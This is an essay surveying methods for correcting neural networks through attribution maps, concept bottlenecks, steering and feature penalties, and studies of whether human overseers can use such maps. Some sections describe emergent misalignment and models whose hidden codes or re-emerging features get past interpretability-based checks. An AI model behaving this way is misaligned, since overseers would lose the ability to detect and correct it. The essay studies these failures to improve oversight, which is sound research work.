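### Masks learned from labels alone

*AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) uses no human editor. At several stages of an image network, a small side network reads the features and produces a grid of zeros and ones, and the model multiplies the features by this grid. The model then adds up the masked features, from the coarse late stages back to the finer early ones, and the final classifier uses only the total.

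Training uses only image labels. On datasets with shortcuts, the researchers also add a penalty of $(r-\tau)^2$ for each mask, where $r$ is the share of the mask that is open. They gradually lower the target $\tau$ from 100% to 25% or 35%. Without the backward pathway, the masks tended to stay fully open despite this penalty, and a doctor can learn nothing from a map of all ones, even though it is still a mediating map.

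Alshami and colleagues conjecture that a model forced to choose some features will choose those that generalize best. It isn't obvious why it would, since bird and background predict the Waterbirds-100 training labels equally well. Any preference for the bird must come from somewhere else, such as the network's earlier training on ImageNet.

The results depended heavily on the network. With ConvNeXt-tiny, a recent design, accuracy on the worst-performing group of Waterbirds-100 images rose from 39.6% to as much as 78.1%. With ResNet-101, it rose from 36.5% to at most 38.8%, which is within the variation between runs. With ResNet-50, it either rose from 41.3% to 52.2% or fell to 40.1%, depending on how many stages had masks.

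They also measured how much of the network's Grad-CAM map fell on the bird. One ConvNeXt version raised worst-group accuracy to 77.1% while this share stayed at 57.2%. On an easier version of the dataset, the same settings raised accuracy from 81.6% to 90.7% while the share fell from 68.3% to 63.0%. As in the X-ray experiments, changes in behaviour did not match changes in the post-hoc maps.

Alshami and colleagues say the masks make it clear which features cause the decision. This is true of positions in the feature grid, but a position in the grid isn't the same as a region of the picture.

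### What gets past a closed gate

By the time a late layer computes its features, earlier layers have mixed information from different parts of the image. Suppose the feature at the lung's position is $x_1 + 0.5x_2$, where $x_2$ is again the tag, and the model computes

$$f = m_1(x_1 + 0.5x_2) + m_2x_2$$

At $x = (1,1)$ with both gates open, the output is 2.5. Closing the tag's gate lowers the output to 1.5, but the tag still contributes 0.5 of that through the lung's gate.

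Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, measured how much this matters. They trained networks to recognize 200 bird species in ordinary photographs and tested them on the same species pasted onto new backgrounds. A segmentation network supplied masks of the birds. One set of networks used them to blank out the background in the image, and another to blank out the background positions in the last layer's features. These are the accuracies on the new backgrounds, in percent:

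| Network | No mask | Late features masked | Image masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, only the classifier trained | 66.0 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B, whole network trained | 76.2 | 78.4 | 87.0 |
| ViT-B, only the classifier trained | 76.6 | 76.6 | 86.9 |
| ViT-B, whole network trained | 68.4 | 74.8 | 88.8 |

In ViT-B, a vision transformer, any part of the image can influence any other from the first layer on. Masking its late features made no difference when the rest of the network was frozen. ConvNeXt mixes information more locally, and with a frozen network, masking its late features worked almost as well as masking the image, with a gap of 2 points. Training the whole network widened the gap to 9 points, possibly because the network learned to carry background information into the positions that cover the bird.

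Masking the image itself avoids the problem, but it requires producing a mask first. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025), one network finds the parts of the object and a second classifies it from those parts alone. The mask is binary and blocks all exchange with the excluded patches in every layer of the second network. On a test that swaps backgrounds, accuracy was 2.4 points lower with random backgrounds than with ones that suited the object, compared with 6.0 points lower for a standard network of the same size.

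A user can edit this model at run time. If one of the parts consistently picks up a spurious object, the user can drop that part for every image, and the second network then never receives those patches. This is much closer to what the doctor wants than turning down a late feature.

### A map that carries the answer

The design by Aniraj and colleagues guarantees that the second network can't use the pixels outside the mask. They write that the guarantee covers any information from outside the mask, but the first network sees the whole picture, and its mask can depend on anything there.

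Suppose a model computes $f = 2m_1x_1$, where $x_1$ is a real sign of disease and $m_1$ is its gate. The model gates out a watermark's pixels completely, but the layers that set the gates have learned to make $m_1$ equal to 1 when the watermark is present and 0.5 when it isn't. For a patient with $x_1 = 1$, the output is 2 with the watermark and 1 without it.

In both cases, the map highlights the sign of disease and gives the watermark a score of zero. The map would therefore already satisfy a penalty on the watermark's entry, and overwriting that entry with zero would change nothing. The doctor could remove the dependence by setting $m_1$ to the same value for every patient, but she would first have to suspect that entry, even though it looks right. Adding the watermark to an image and checking whether the output changes would expose the problem immediately.

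Restricting the gates to zero and one doesn't rule this out. The model could open a gate over a blank corner of the image only when there is a watermark, and the second network could learn what the open gate means. Ten such gates have 1,024 possible settings, enough to give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own code. The Attention Branch Network's map could carry even more information, since it has 196 values and comes from a branch trained to classify the image.

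Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that when popular methods train the network that selects inputs together with the one that makes predictions, the selector can encode the answer in its choice of inputs. They instead use a predictor that estimates the label from any subset of the input. Since it has to work for every subset, it shouldn't learn to treat one selector's choices as a code. They use this predictor both to train better selectors and to detect explanations that encode the answer.

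Aniraj and colleagues also discuss this risk. Their first network is trained with extra losses that push it to find coherent parts shared by all the classes. These losses should leave less room for a code, but they don't rule one out.

### Whether the later layers use the map

A mediating map can also fail because the rest of the network hardly responds to it. Attention in language models is the best-known case. An attention layer takes one vector $h_i$ for each word and computes a weighted average:

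$$\sum_i a_ih_i, \qquad \sum_i a_i = 1$$

Editing the weights $a_i$, which look like a ready-made attribution map over the words, does not always change the output. If earlier layers have spread the content of the sentence so evenly that every $h_i$ equals the same vector $h$, the weighted average is $h$ for any choice of weights.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied models that classify texts and answer questions. Most of the models used recurrent networks, which pass information from word to word before the attention layer. The attention weights often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of removing words. Shuffling the weights often changed the output very little, and Jain and Wallace could often find a very different set of weights that gave almost the same prediction.

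Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They pointed out that a model computes its attention weights together with everything else, so changing them by hand for one input at a time doesn't show that a trained model would ever produce the altered weights. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. On some datasets, they found that models with equal weights for all words did about as well as models with learned weights, so attention could explain little there. On others, the learned weights helped a simpler model that processed each word separately, which suggests they contained information about which words mattered.

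Much of this dispute is about what counts as an explanation, but an overseer who wants to edit the attention weights mainly needs to know whether her edit will change the output. The shuffling experiment is the more relevant evidence for her, because if shuffled weights give the same answer, a careful correction may well give the same answer too. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to changing the weights by hand on one input doesn't help her, since her edit would be the same kind of change. The alternative weights that Jain and Wallace searched for are weaker evidence, because weights selected to leave the output unchanged may not resemble the ones a person would choose.

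### Correcting concepts instead of places

All these maps mark locations in the image, so they can't separate a digit's colour from its shape. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) replaces the map with a layer of named concepts. One network predicts the concepts $\hat c = g(x)$ from the image, and a second predicts the label $f(\hat c)$ from the concepts alone. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can overwrite the bone spur value, and the second network recalculates the diagnosis.

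In a test on knee X-rays, the model graded arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The concept models were about as accurate as an ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.42 to 0.44 grades compared with 0.44. Replacing two predicted concepts with their true values cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

The corrections came from the dataset's labels, not from radiologists working with the model. Corrections also helped on a second task, recognizing bird species from 112 attributes, but making a large difference required correcting several groups of attributes. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the bird results are optimistic because they assume that experts never make mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same attributes.

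How a model is trained affects how well corrections work. Koh and colleagues trained some models in two separate steps, with the second network learning from the true concepts. These models were slightly worse without corrections but had the lowest error once all ten concepts were corrected. Other models learned both steps together, with a weight that set how much the concepts counted. When that weight was very low, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

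Koh and colleagues also pasted each bird species onto its own type of background, then changed the pairing in the test images. The ordinary network got 62.7% of these images wrong, and the concept models got 48–50% wrong. The concepts helped because many species share them, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds. A concept that always came with the same background wouldn't help in this way.

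Entering a concept's true value can make a prediction worse because the concept scores can contain more than the concepts, a problem known as leakage. Suppose a model gives "bone spur" a score of 1.0 when an X-ray shows both a spur and a hospital tag, and 0.8 when it shows a spur without a tag. The second network has learned to treat any score above 0.9 as severe. A doctor looks at an untagged X-ray, agrees that there is a spur, and enters 1 to confirm it. The grade then changes to severe. The concept score plays the same role here as the gate in the watermark example.

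*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by comparing the model with the best possible predictor that knows only the true concepts:

$$\Lambda = \max(ACC_f - ACC_{Optimal},\, 0)$$

If the true concepts allow at most 80% accuracy and the model reaches 85%, the extra 5 points must come from something else. But a leaky model that reaches only 78% would get a score of zero, so a zero doesn't rule out leakage.

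Rounding every concept to yes or no would stop the code in the bone spur example. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that do this, but calls the restriction ad hoc. Even with rounding, the model can still signal the presence of the tag by flipping an unimportant concept.

More recent work tries to remove the leakage through training. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a loss that penalizes label information in the concept scores, and reports 30% less leakage and about half the concept error. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) limits how much information the concepts can carry. Accuracy rose with every additional group of concepts the researchers corrected, though these corrections were also simulated.

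Rising accuracy shows that correct concept values help. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) adds a useful check by also setting concepts to incorrect values. These should damage the predictions of a model that relies on its concepts and barely affect those of a model that bypasses them. Models that scored higher on the paper's measure of concept quality gained more from correct values and lost more from incorrect ones. According to the paper, this test measures responsiveness and does not directly measure leakage.

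*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that some leakage is necessary. If the list of concepts is incomplete, a model without leakage can't use the missing information, so it can't be accurate. The paper points to models that represent each concept with a list of numbers computed from the image. Correcting a concept in these models swaps one list of numbers for another, and both can carry the extra information, so the model can respond to corrections and stay accurate. According to the paper, such designs don't guarantee that the leakage will be harmless.

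For a doctor, that depends on what has leaked. A subtle sign of disease that nobody put on the list is worth keeping. But if the hospital tag has leaked, a correction that preserves the leaked information also preserves the shortcut, and accuracy on patients from the same hospitals could still rise with every concept she corrects. To check whether the grade depends on the tag, she would have to set all the concepts to their correct values, swap the tag, and see whether the grade changes.

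## Correcting language models: maps and internal features

Most of the networks discussed so far output a single label or answer, and even the text models in *ER-Test* were classifiers. The models most people use now can write long passages, and some can also operate software. In *Where Not to Learn* (2026), Chen, Sun and colleagues tried map correction on ordinary image classifiers and on a multimodal language model that taps buttons on a phone screen.

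### Finding a region that is enough

Their map comes from a search instead of a gradient. The program cuts the image into 50 regions and adds them one at a time, each time choosing the region that, together with those already chosen, best supports the model's decision. It stops when the model is more than 80% confident from the chosen regions alone, or after ten regions. This step-by-step search finds a small sufficient set, though not always the smallest.

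Let $F$ score how well a set of regions supports the decision, let $v_1$ be the first region chosen, and let $\phi(v,H)$ be the overlap between region $v$ and the human mask $H$. The main penalty for each image is

$$L_{deviation} = F(v_1)\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\phi(v_1,H)<\tau\big]$$

The last factor is 1 when the overlap is below a threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, so the penalty applies only when the most influential region lies mostly outside the mask. Chen and colleagues object that earlier methods push everything outside the mask towards zero, even though some of those regions may matter more than others. In their formulas, even when the top region is acceptable, a second penalty still applies to any later region outside the mask that adds more than a set amount to $F$. Their statement that the other regions can then contribute freely is therefore not quite accurate.

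This kind of penalty could penalize the earlier cubic function for relying on the hospital tag, even though its gradient for the tag is zero at every training point. If $F$ is the model's output when it receives only the chosen region, then $F$ is 1 for the tag alone.

The baselines were ordinary fine-tuning, the Ross penalty and two methods that supervise Grad-CAM-style maps. The table gives accuracy and the pointing game (how often the map's peak is on the object), both in percent:

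| Network and dataset | Accuracy, fine-tuning | Accuracy, best earlier map method | Accuracy, new method | Pointing, fine-tuning | Pointing, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Saliency-Bench | 60.8 | 64.0 | 65.5 | 52.3 | 56.5 |
| ViT, Saliency-Bench | 51.5 | 53.7 | 56.9 | 43.6 | 54.6 |
| ResNet-101, Saliency-Bench | 55.0 | 55.2 | 55.9 | 62.4 | 69.8 |
| CLIP, ImageNet-S | 79.7 | 79.0 | 79.7 | 70.0 | 77.1 |
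| ViT, ImageNet-S | 67.1 | 69.7 | 72.1 | 80.4 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet-S | 70.7 | 72.3 | 72.5 | 84.5 | 86.7 |

Accuracy is on average 3.0 points higher than with fine-tuning and 1.5 points higher than with the best earlier map method. For CLIP on ImageNet-S, the pointing score rose by 7 points while accuracy barely changed. The pointing scores use the same map method as training, which favours the new method.

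Chen and colleagues didn't report a test with random masks or a known shortcut, so the usual doubt about what caused the gains remains. They also tested the networks on images with added noise and describe the result as better robustness. That seems fair for ResNet. For CLIP, the new method stayed ahead, but its accuracy fell by 3.9 points with noise, compared with 0.8 for fine-tuning. The search is also slow, increasing the time for one epoch of training CLIP on Saliency-Bench from 43 seconds to almost 8 minutes.

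The phone agent receives a screenshot and a request, writes a short thought, and outputs a point to tap. Human annotators drew a box around the correct button for each of 936 tasks. With ordinary fine-tuning, the only baseline, the agent tapped inside the box 84.6% of the time. Adding the map penalty raised this to 89.2%. Chen and colleagues don't state the size of the test set, but the percentages are consistent with 65 screens, which would make the gain three screens.

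A bigger problem with this test is that the mask is practically the answer. A tap counts as correct if it lands inside the box, and the penalty trains the agent to rely on that same box. The agent may have improved simply because it got more information about where to tap.

In one failure, both agents returned a status message when they should have tapped a "follow" button. The ordinary agent's map highlighted the "like" button, while the corrected agent's map highlighted "follow", so the correction fixed the map but not the action.

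### What an input map leaves out

Chen and colleagues draw one heat map for the agent's thought and tap together, so a viewer can't tell whether a highlighted button influenced the thought, the tap or both. A separate map for every generated token (a word or piece of a word) would help, but a 300-token answer would need 300 maps, and someone would have to decide what each token should depend on.

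A language model also reads its own earlier text. It produces an answer $y$ to an input $x$ one token at a time:

$$P(y\mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is everything the model has written so far. Suppose it writes a diagnosis $y_1$ and then a treatment $y_2$. The diagnosis copies the hospital tag, $y_1 = x_2$, and the treatment follows from the diagnosis, $y_2 = y_1$. With the written diagnosis held fixed, the treatment's gradient with respect to the tag is zero, so penalizing that gradient has no effect. But if you remove the tag and have the model write the whole report again, both lines change. In this toy example, you could trace the dependence back through the diagnosis, but real tokens are discrete choices, so an ordinary gradient doesn't pass through them.

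Some developers are trying to build better attribution into the model itself. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B. Its developers say it can attribute any group of generated tokens to input tokens, human-understandable concepts and training data. They propose correcting the model by changing the concepts rather than the input map.

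Some faults have no location in the input. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. For instance, a model trained to write code with hidden security holes may suggest self-harm in response to an everyday lifestyle question. There is no part of that question for a mask to mark, because the problem is a tendency the model picked up in training.

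### Removing a direction during training

Researchers name a concept bottleneck model's concepts in advance, but in an ordinary language model they have to look for the concept among the activations, the numbers the model computes for each token at each layer. They often find that a trait corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that moving the activations in that direction makes the trait stronger.

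Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes such directions while the model is learning. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted concept, it replaces the activations $h$ with

$$h' = h - VV^\top h$$

The same projection applies in the backward pass. After fine-tuning, the model runs without it.

The hospital tag example shows why this can work. Let $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with both inputs equal to 1 for every sick patient and 0 for every healthy one. Starting from zero weights, ordinary gradient descent reaches $(0.5, 0.5)$. If we remove $x_2$ during training, the gradient for $w_2$ is zero and the weights become $(1, 0)$. Putting $x_2$ back afterwards changes nothing. But if $w_2$ had started at 0.6, it would still be 0.6 at the end, so in this example removing $x_2$ keeps the model from learning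 to depend on it but doesn't undo a dependence that already exists.

Unlike a map penalty, CAFT changes the model's computation during training, so its effect doesn't depend on a map or any other report being faithful. It does depend on $V$ being the right set of directions. Like a map penalty, it also doesn't stop the model from using another input that copies the tag.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested CAFT against several other methods on nine tasks. The paper points out that setting the learning rate to zero would prevent emergent misalignment perfectly, so a useful method must also let the model learn what it should. Each dataset therefore teaches a wanted and an unwanted trait together. One dataset consists of reckless extreme-sports advice translated into French. The model should learn to answer in French without becoming generally misaligned.

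Averaged over the nine tasks, CAFT gave a worse trade-off between the two traits than the best methods, which included preventative steering and the paper's own. The confidence intervals were wide, and the ranking varied a lot between tasks. The comparison doesn't include a version of CAFT that removes random directions.

That control would be easy to pass anyway. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) explains that a random direction in a $d$-dimensional space has an expected squared overlap of only $1/d$ with any fixed direction. For $d = 4096$, that is about 0.02%, so removing one random direction barely affects the concept. In that study's ablations, removing the chosen directions reduced the separation between concepts by 66.3% on average, while the effect of removing random ones stayed at the chance level. A tougher control would remove directions that the model uses heavily for something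 else.

### Supplying the trait so the model doesn't learn it

Preventative steering, from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), adds an "evil" vector to a model's activations during fine-tuning to stop the model from becoming "evil".

The procedure begins by having a model answer questions under a prompt that makes it evil and under one that makes it good. The average activation for the evil answers minus the average for the good ones is the persona vector $v$. During fine-tuning, the activations at a chosen layer become

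$$\tilde h = h + \epsilon v$$

and after fine-tuning the vector comes off.

A one-number example shows how steering a model toward a trait during training can keep it from learning that trait. Suppose a trait level of 1 best fits the training data, and the model's own level is $a$. Ordinary training moves $a$ to 1. Steering adds $\epsilon$ to the model's level, so the total is $a + \epsilon$ and training moves $a$ to $1-\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 1$, $a$ goes to 0 and the model does not learn the trait. At $\epsilon = 2$, training pushes $a$ down to −1.

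Real models only partly fit this picture. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found that steering did reverse the training signal along the persona vector. But when they removed that part of the signal, the defence weakened without disappearing, so something else must also contribute.

Preventative steering also passed the placebo control, while HINT and SCR failed their equivalent of it. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on strongly evil answers gave an average evil score of 91.7 out of 100, as judged by another language model, and preventative steering cut this to 33.3. Steering with a random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait, and steering with a vector for sycophancy left 95%. Using a random vector is a better control than removing a random direction, because the random vector disturbs the activations by the same amount as the real one.

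When Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil answers in capital letters, steering also hindered the model from learning the capitals. A selective defence would have blocked only the evil. Without steering, 99.4% of the output was in capitals, compared with only 50.8% with steering. Stronger steering stopped nearly all the evil but also blocked the capitals.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested the same method on four datasets of harmful code or advice. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers without steering and with it, from single runs:

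| Fine-tuning data | Unrelated questions | Questions like the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 → 0.1 | 51.6 → 51.3 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 → 1.0 | 22.7 → 3.9 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 → 0.2 | 51.7 → 29.7 |
| Security advice | 26.3 → 1.8 | 16.8 → 6.2 |

Steering reduced emergent misalignment by 96.6% on average. The last column shows how much of the bad advice the model learned. In this test, the bad advice stands for any narrow lesson in the data, so a low number is a drawback. On three of the four datasets, steering also blocked much of that lesson.

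Results were better on harmless tasks, at least in ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, was 48.8% with steering and 41.6% without. In reinforcement learning, steering did serious damage. Training on maths problems normally raised a smaller model's score from 66.3% to 90.7%, but with the evil vector added it ended at 66.0% or 38.3%, depending on the steering strength. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it generates itself, and here it generated them while steered.

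A much simpler method did almost as well. Kaczér and colleagues mixed 5% ordinary safe examples into the training data, choosing ones to which misaligned models assigned low probability, and cut emergent misalignment by 94.3%. The models still learned the narrow tasks, though they gave more incoherent answers than with steering.

### Penalizing internal features

Researchers can also penalize an internal feature in much the same way as an attribution map. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a small number of active features from a very large list, to find which features differed between a normal model and a misaligned one. They then tested these candidates by steering, and kept a feature only if strengthening it made the normal model misaligned and reversing it made the misaligned model better (or the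 other way round, for features that misalignment weakens).

They kept 20 features. If $z_k$ is the activation of feature $k$ and $z_k^{base}$ its value in a frozen copy of the original model, the penalty for features that rise with misalignment is

$$\lambda\sum_k \max\big(0,\; z_k - z_k^{base}\big)^2$$

with a mirrored term for features that fall. Averaged over six kinds of harmful fine-tuning data, this reduced emergent misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.1%. Penalizing random features, or simply the ones that had changed most, gave a partial reduction or none. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's own comparison, the method had a better trade-off than preventative steering.

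But with more epochs of training, the misalignment came back, even under strong penalties. Freezing all the layers after the penalized one didn't prevent this. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search after the misalignment returned, they found new features in the same layer that could control it, and penalizing the old and new features together kept misalignment lower. The result fits the earlier worry that optimizing against an interpretability tool weakens it. Steering had shown that the 20 original features mattered at the start, but the model could also become misaligned in other ways.

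### Using attribution to decide where to edit

Attribution can also guide a direct change to a model's weights. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) do this for image classifiers. They start with a corrupted image $\tilde x$, such as one with a misleading coloured patch, and a cleaned copy $x$. They then use integrated gradients, with the corrupted image as the baseline, to divide the change in output among the features of each layer. The scores in every layer add up to the same total, $f(x) - f(\tilde x)$, so the layers can be compared.

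The program combines these scores with the direction of the planned edit and picks the layer where the edit should help most. It then changes that layer's weights $W$ to

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top$$

Here $k^*$ is the layer's input for the corrupted image, and the program sets the vector $\Lambda$ so that the layer responds as it would to the clean image. The matrix $C$ summarizes the layer's usual inputs and limits the damage to the layer's other responses.

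Yang and colleagues report that a single cleaned image can be enough for the edit. Their method uses attribution only to choose which layer to edit, so a poor map would make the edit less effective, and testing the edited network on patched images would reveal this. They did not test language models, where other editing methods choose layers by causal tests on individual tokens.

### Finding the feature before training

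All these methods need someone to specify what is wrong, as an annotation mask does. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, look for possible problems in the training data before training begins. Their data are pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, which teach a model what people prefer. They run a sparse autoencoder on both answers in each pair and look for groups of features that are more active in the chosen answers.

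On Dolci, a public dataset of this kind, the predicted feature changes closely matched those seen after training ($R^2 = 0.9$). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (0.58). Safety refusals were among the behaviors predicted to change, and the model's safety score did fall after training.

The researchers then tried several ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait. They rewrote 5% of the data to teach traits such as overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins. Steering during training, subtracting the trait's score from the reward, and using a prompt that asked for the trait during training only all reduced these traits substantially. Deleting the offending tokens worked less well for traits that were spread through a whole answer.

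The analysis can show that the data reward more refusals on a certain kind of prompt. A person has to read some of those prompts to decide whether the refusals are a safeguard or needless caution.

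## Whether people can find and supply the right corrections

Most experiments so far don't test whether people can find and supply the right corrections. Researchers take the corrections from the dataset's labels, or draw masks around a shortcut they already know about. A doctor who oversees a real network has to read its attribution map, notice that something is wrong and mark what should change, and she can fail at any of these steps.

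### Reading a map

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether an image network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants studied 12 similar examples with the network's answers, half of which were right. One group also saw an attribution map for every example.

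People with maps predicted the network's output correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = 0.045). The network marked the animal as present in 10 of the 14 photographs, four of them wrongly, so both groups did worse than the 71% they would have scored by answering "yes" every time.

Participants also overestimated the network's accuracy. They predicted that it would be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right on only 42.9% of these photographs. An overseer mostly needs to anticipate the network's mistakes, and participants predicted these less accurately than its correct detections. Their predictions were right 79.4% of the time when the network correctly detected an animal, 46.9% when it reported an animal that wasn't there, and 36.7% when it missed one.

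The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Of the features that participants with maps thought the network used, 83.9% were things a map could highlight, such as legs or outlines, compared with 54.6% for participants without maps, who mentioned colour and background more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that maps may draw attention away from properties like contrast and lighting, which can affect the output but have no location to highlight.

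These maps may have been unfaithful. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by simulating the AI, so they knew the correct explanation. Their 200 participants looked at wiggly curves, each with a peak or a valley added at a random place. A peak meant class A and a valley meant class B, but similar bumps elsewhere in the curve made the added one hard to find without help. A heatmap covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right region, depending on the group. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback, then 20 without. Guessing would score 50%.

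| Overlap with the right region | Average accuracy (%) | Difference from full overlap, in standard deviations | People who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0 | – | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5 | −0.31 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4 | −0.76 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5 | −0.87 | 2 of 48 |

Faithfulness mattered here, although the comparison between the 100% and 85% groups was inconclusive. But even a perfect heatmap wasn't enough for many people. In the 100% group, 23 people scored at least 80%, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. The heatmap showed people where to look, but they still had to work out that the rule depended on the direction of the bump.

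Their confidence was a bad guide. In the 55% group, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. (Every group had some kind of heatmap, so the study can't show whether a bad one is worse than none.)

Predicting a model's output may be harder than what an overseer needs to do. If she can change the output by editing the input, she has learned something useful. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues tested this in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) with 173 crowdworkers and models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are only about 60% accurate at this task, while the language model BERT was 89.8% accurate, so participants couldn't rely on their own judgement.

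Each participant edited reviews to lower the model's confidence in its original answer, without changing the opinion of the hotel. They could watch the confidence change as they typed. During 20 practice reviews, most groups also had highlighted words. The highlights were absent from the 10 test reviews. These are the results for BERT:

| Help during practice | Confidence drop in practice (points) | Confidence drop in test (points) | Answers flipped in test (%) |
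|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 9.2 | 12.4 |
| LIME | 10.2 | 6.1 | 7.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.5 | 10.4 | 13.6 |
| Word weights from a simple imitation of BERT | 22.6 | 14.9 | 21.3 |
| The same, plus a list of the strongest words | 29.9 | 23.6 | 31.6 |

Integrated gradients helped while they were on the screen, but the benefit didn't reliably carry over to the test. LIME didn't help at all, though people weren't ignoring the highlights. They edited the top fifth of highlighted words about twice as often as expected by chance.

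The most useful aid was a list of words from a linear model trained to imitate BERT. The model gives each word a single weight that applies to every review, and the list showed the 20 strongest words for each class. Only this list produced a clearly significant improvement in the test. A list like this shows patterns that hold across the data, which a person who sees one map at a time has to work out for herself. Still, none of the aids made people better at guessing BERT's answer to a new review.

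### Finding a fault nobody suspects

If a doctor already suspects that the model relies on the hospital tag, she can test for that and correct it without a map. A map would be far more valuable if it revealed a shortcut she hadn't thought of, because she wouldn't have known to design a test or a mask for it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this problem with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted one of three shortcuts in the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to images the network had put in other classes moved more than 85% of them to the shortcut's class. For a normal network, this share had to stay below 10% for every shortcut.

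They then compared maps using a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. When the hand X-rays contained the tag, the input gradients of the network that relied on the tag had a similarity of 0.65 to an ideal map highlighting only the tag. The similarity was 0.21 for the blurred background. So gradients could help confirm a visible shortcut, but were much worse for one that changed the texture of a large area.

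The maps also gave false alarms. On the dog photographs, the gradient map's similarity to the ideal map was 0.71 for a network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for a normal network given tagged photographs. Someone reading these maps would probably have concluded that both networks relied on the tag, though the normal one did not.

In the study's user experiment, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. Among those who weren't warned, people who saw gradient-based maps gave the network that relied on a shortcut a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from people who saw only its predictions. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps were ineffective, because a 3 isn't a rejection. I think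 that is slightly harsh, since the maps did lower the rating and the normal network kept its 4, though a neutral rating wouldn't stop an organization from using the network.

A warning didn't help people who had attribution maps, and they still gave the shortcut network a 3. The only group to reject it, whose median rating was 2, had both a warning and a method that measures how much a class depends on a concept the user names. That method requires the user to name the right concept, which she can't do when the shortcut is unknown.

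Part of the difficulty is choosing which maps to look at. A map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. If the tag appears in 1% of images and the doctor looks at maps for 50 random ones, the chance that she sees even one tagged image is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

She would then have to recognize what she saw. The Covid study was about the easiest case for this, because the letter "R" was a visible object in an image of the class it predicted.

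In a reply to this study, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that the maps contain the information but people can't see it. They replaced the human reader with a classifier trained to tell whether a map came from a network with a shortcut. They trained 100 networks with each shortcut and 100 without, and kept 30 of each for testing. On simple pictures of shapes, the classifier was right about 80% of the time for a planted square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread across the image. It could often tell even when the picture didn't contain the shortcut, and was right 84% of the time for images of the affected class without the square.

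Cardozo and colleagues found that maps made of random noise could score above 0.99 on two of Adebayo and colleagues' three similarity measures, so a high score doesn't show what information a map contains.

But the classifier, unlike the doctor, learned from the maps of networks with the same planted shortcut, so someone had to know the shortcut to build the training set. The result shows that maps can contain traces of a shortcut that people miss. To help an overseer, a classifier would have to recognize kinds of shortcut it wasn't trained on, and these results don't show whether one can.

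### Marking the remedy

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) describes a method, CAIPI, that a person could use to correct the faults she finds. In each round, the program picks an unlabelled example that should be informative and shows her the model's prediction with a LIME explanation. If the prediction is wrong, she supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, she marks the irrelevant parts. The program then makes copies of the example with those parts changed and the label kept, adds them to the training data and retrains the model.

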